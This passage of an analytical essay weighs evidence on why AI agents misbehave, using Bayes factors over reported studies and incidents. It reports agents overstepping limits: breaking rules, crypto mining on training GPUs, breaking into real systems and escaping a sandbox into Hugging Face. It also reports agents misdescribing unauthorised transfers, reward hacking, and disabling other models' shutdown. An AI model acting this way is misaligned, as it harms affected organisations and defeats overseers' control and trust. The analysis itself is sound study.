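The contrast between 17 and 1 tests whether the models want extra resources or control for their own sake. If they did, or if they took shortcuts out of habit, it shouldn't matter much whether the shortcut helped with the task. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand and the runs are independent, the Bayes factor is about 185 in favor of the hypothesis that usefulness matters, over the hypothesis that it doesn't. The runs aren't independent, though, because three tasks accounted for 85% of all the shortcuts and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of them. The true factor is therefore smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion that usefulness matters.

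Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, a factor of 9.3 (95% interval roughly 3.4 to 25, if the runs are independent). Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. An observer who sees a model break a rule to get something should therefore first check whether it could have done its job any other way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, cites a report of a similar result in chess, where agents sometimes altered the board to beat a stronger program, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

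Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the transcripts of the 86 shortcuts. In 74 of the 83 they confirmed as attempts to complete the task, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits before acting. Misreading therefore doesn't fully explain the shortcuts, since many of these models had opened the rule and broke it anyway to finish the task. Some then described their actions inaccurately, for instance by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

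These experiments change a model's circumstances but not its final goal. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, come closer to comparing goals. They made seven models administrators of a simulated computer system and looked for power-seeking, such as models giving themselves unnecessary privileges. Over 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When they prompted models to seek power, they detected power-seeking every time.

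Power-seeking in this environment is therefore at least about 20 times as likely when someone has told the model to seek power as when it is doing its ordinary work. Other language models judged which behaviour was power-seeking and tended to include harmless excesses, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the rates using human labels. The factor of 20 also applies to a goal that someone wrote in a prompt. Neither these tests nor those of Biyani and colleagues measure how often a model seeks power when training has given it a goal that nobody intended, which an observer would need to know for the comparison that worries people most.

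### Protecting other models

Imitation is the hardest of the three explanations to test. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models interfered with the shutdown of *other* models (Fortune, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a friendly history with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that the prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned task.

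A desire to survive or to finish its work gives a model little reason to protect others. A second Fortune article (2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, including strangers. If an observer expects such conduct in 20% of runs under this imitation hypothesis and 2% under either of the other two, one case favours imitation over each of them by a factor of 10.

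But the researchers also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, which the observer would have trouble distinguishing from imitation. A model that learned from human writing to protect others might do so out of habit or because it has acquired the goal. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see what the model does when protecting another model doesn't resemble any situation people write about.

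### Mining cryptocurrency during training

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately tempted the models. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on building a coding agent called ROME, describes a case that surprised its developers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across multiple runs, and the times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. In one episode, it also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine.

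The developers say that no prompt contained instructions to do any of this and that the tasks didn't require it. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning.

If ROME was mining as a means to some other goal, the mining doesn't show what that goal was. But it is evidence against the hypothesis that ROME was just doing its assigned work well, because the money wouldn't have helped with that work.

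It is less clear that ROME was pursuing any further goal. An agent in training tries many commands, and the code ROME learned from may well have included mining programs, so it could have run one as it might any other familiar program. What happened to the proceeds would be more informative than the mining itself, because an agent that wanted money for something would try to keep control of it and spend it, while one reproducing a familiar pattern probably wouldn't.

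### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of models that broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Both accounts include details about what the models were trying to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models whose task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the tests, they did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

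One of the models, Mythos 5, set out to publish a booby-trapped software package. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. When it couldn't find a free phone number, it tried several ways to get money, but none worked. Those attempts alone would not have revealed its goal, but the earlier steps in the transcript show what the money was for.

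Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own. Up to a point, a model that believes it is taking part in an exercise behaves just like one that doesn't care whom it harms. Its behaviour is better evidence of which it is once it has reason to think that the target is real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and carried on, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped.

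A false belief about internet access can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there. The model may still have misunderstood what the testers were allowing.

In a larger case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to reward hacking, because the agents were stuck on difficult test questions and went looking for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.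 An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. As in the office tasks, the misbehavior was concentrated on tasks where honest attempts had failed.

Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Many agents kept working for days after finding the correct answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. An agent that wanted only the answer would have stopped, so their persistence is good evidence that they were trying to satisfy the grader. It reveals more about what they wanted than collecting passwords and access does.

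### Uneventful runs

People hear about the night an agent started mining cryptocurrency and not about all the nights when it didn't. This changes the likelihood, because the observer's evidence is no longer "the agent did this in a run I watched" but "the agent did this in at least one of N runs, and someone told me". Suppose that an agent with a persistent goal of acquiring resources would take some in 1% of its runs, and an agent without one would do so by accident in 0.01%. If the developers always report an episode when there is one, the factor for the persistent goal is

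[1 − (1 − 0.01)^N] / [1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N]

The middle column of the table uses this formula. The last column shows what the factor would be if they also reported the number of runs and that only one had an episode.

| Number of runs (N) | Factor if the report says only that it happened | Factor if the report says it happened once in N runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 64 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 0.005 |
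| 10,000 | 1.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴² |

After 10,000 runs, either kind of agent would probably have produced at least one story, so hearing one is hardly evidence. Knowing that there was only one episode in all those runs would be overwhelming evidence against a persistent goal, since an agent with such a goal should have produced about a hundred. ROME's developers describe repeated violations, which are more informative than a single one, but an observer who doesn't know how many runs were uneventful can't tell which row of the table applies. If she doesn't know N, she has to average the numerator and denominator of the formula over the values she thinks possible, which requires another prior.

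Anthropic disclosed that its staff searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found unauthorised access to real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same exercise, so the six cases are closer to three independent events.

Even this count doesn't show how readily the models would do it again, because it includes every run with a possible route to the internet, even any in which the model solved the exercise easily and had no reason to look further. If the model was stuck and had an open connection in only 600 of the runs, the rate in those runs was 1%, the same as for the agent with a persistent goal in the table.
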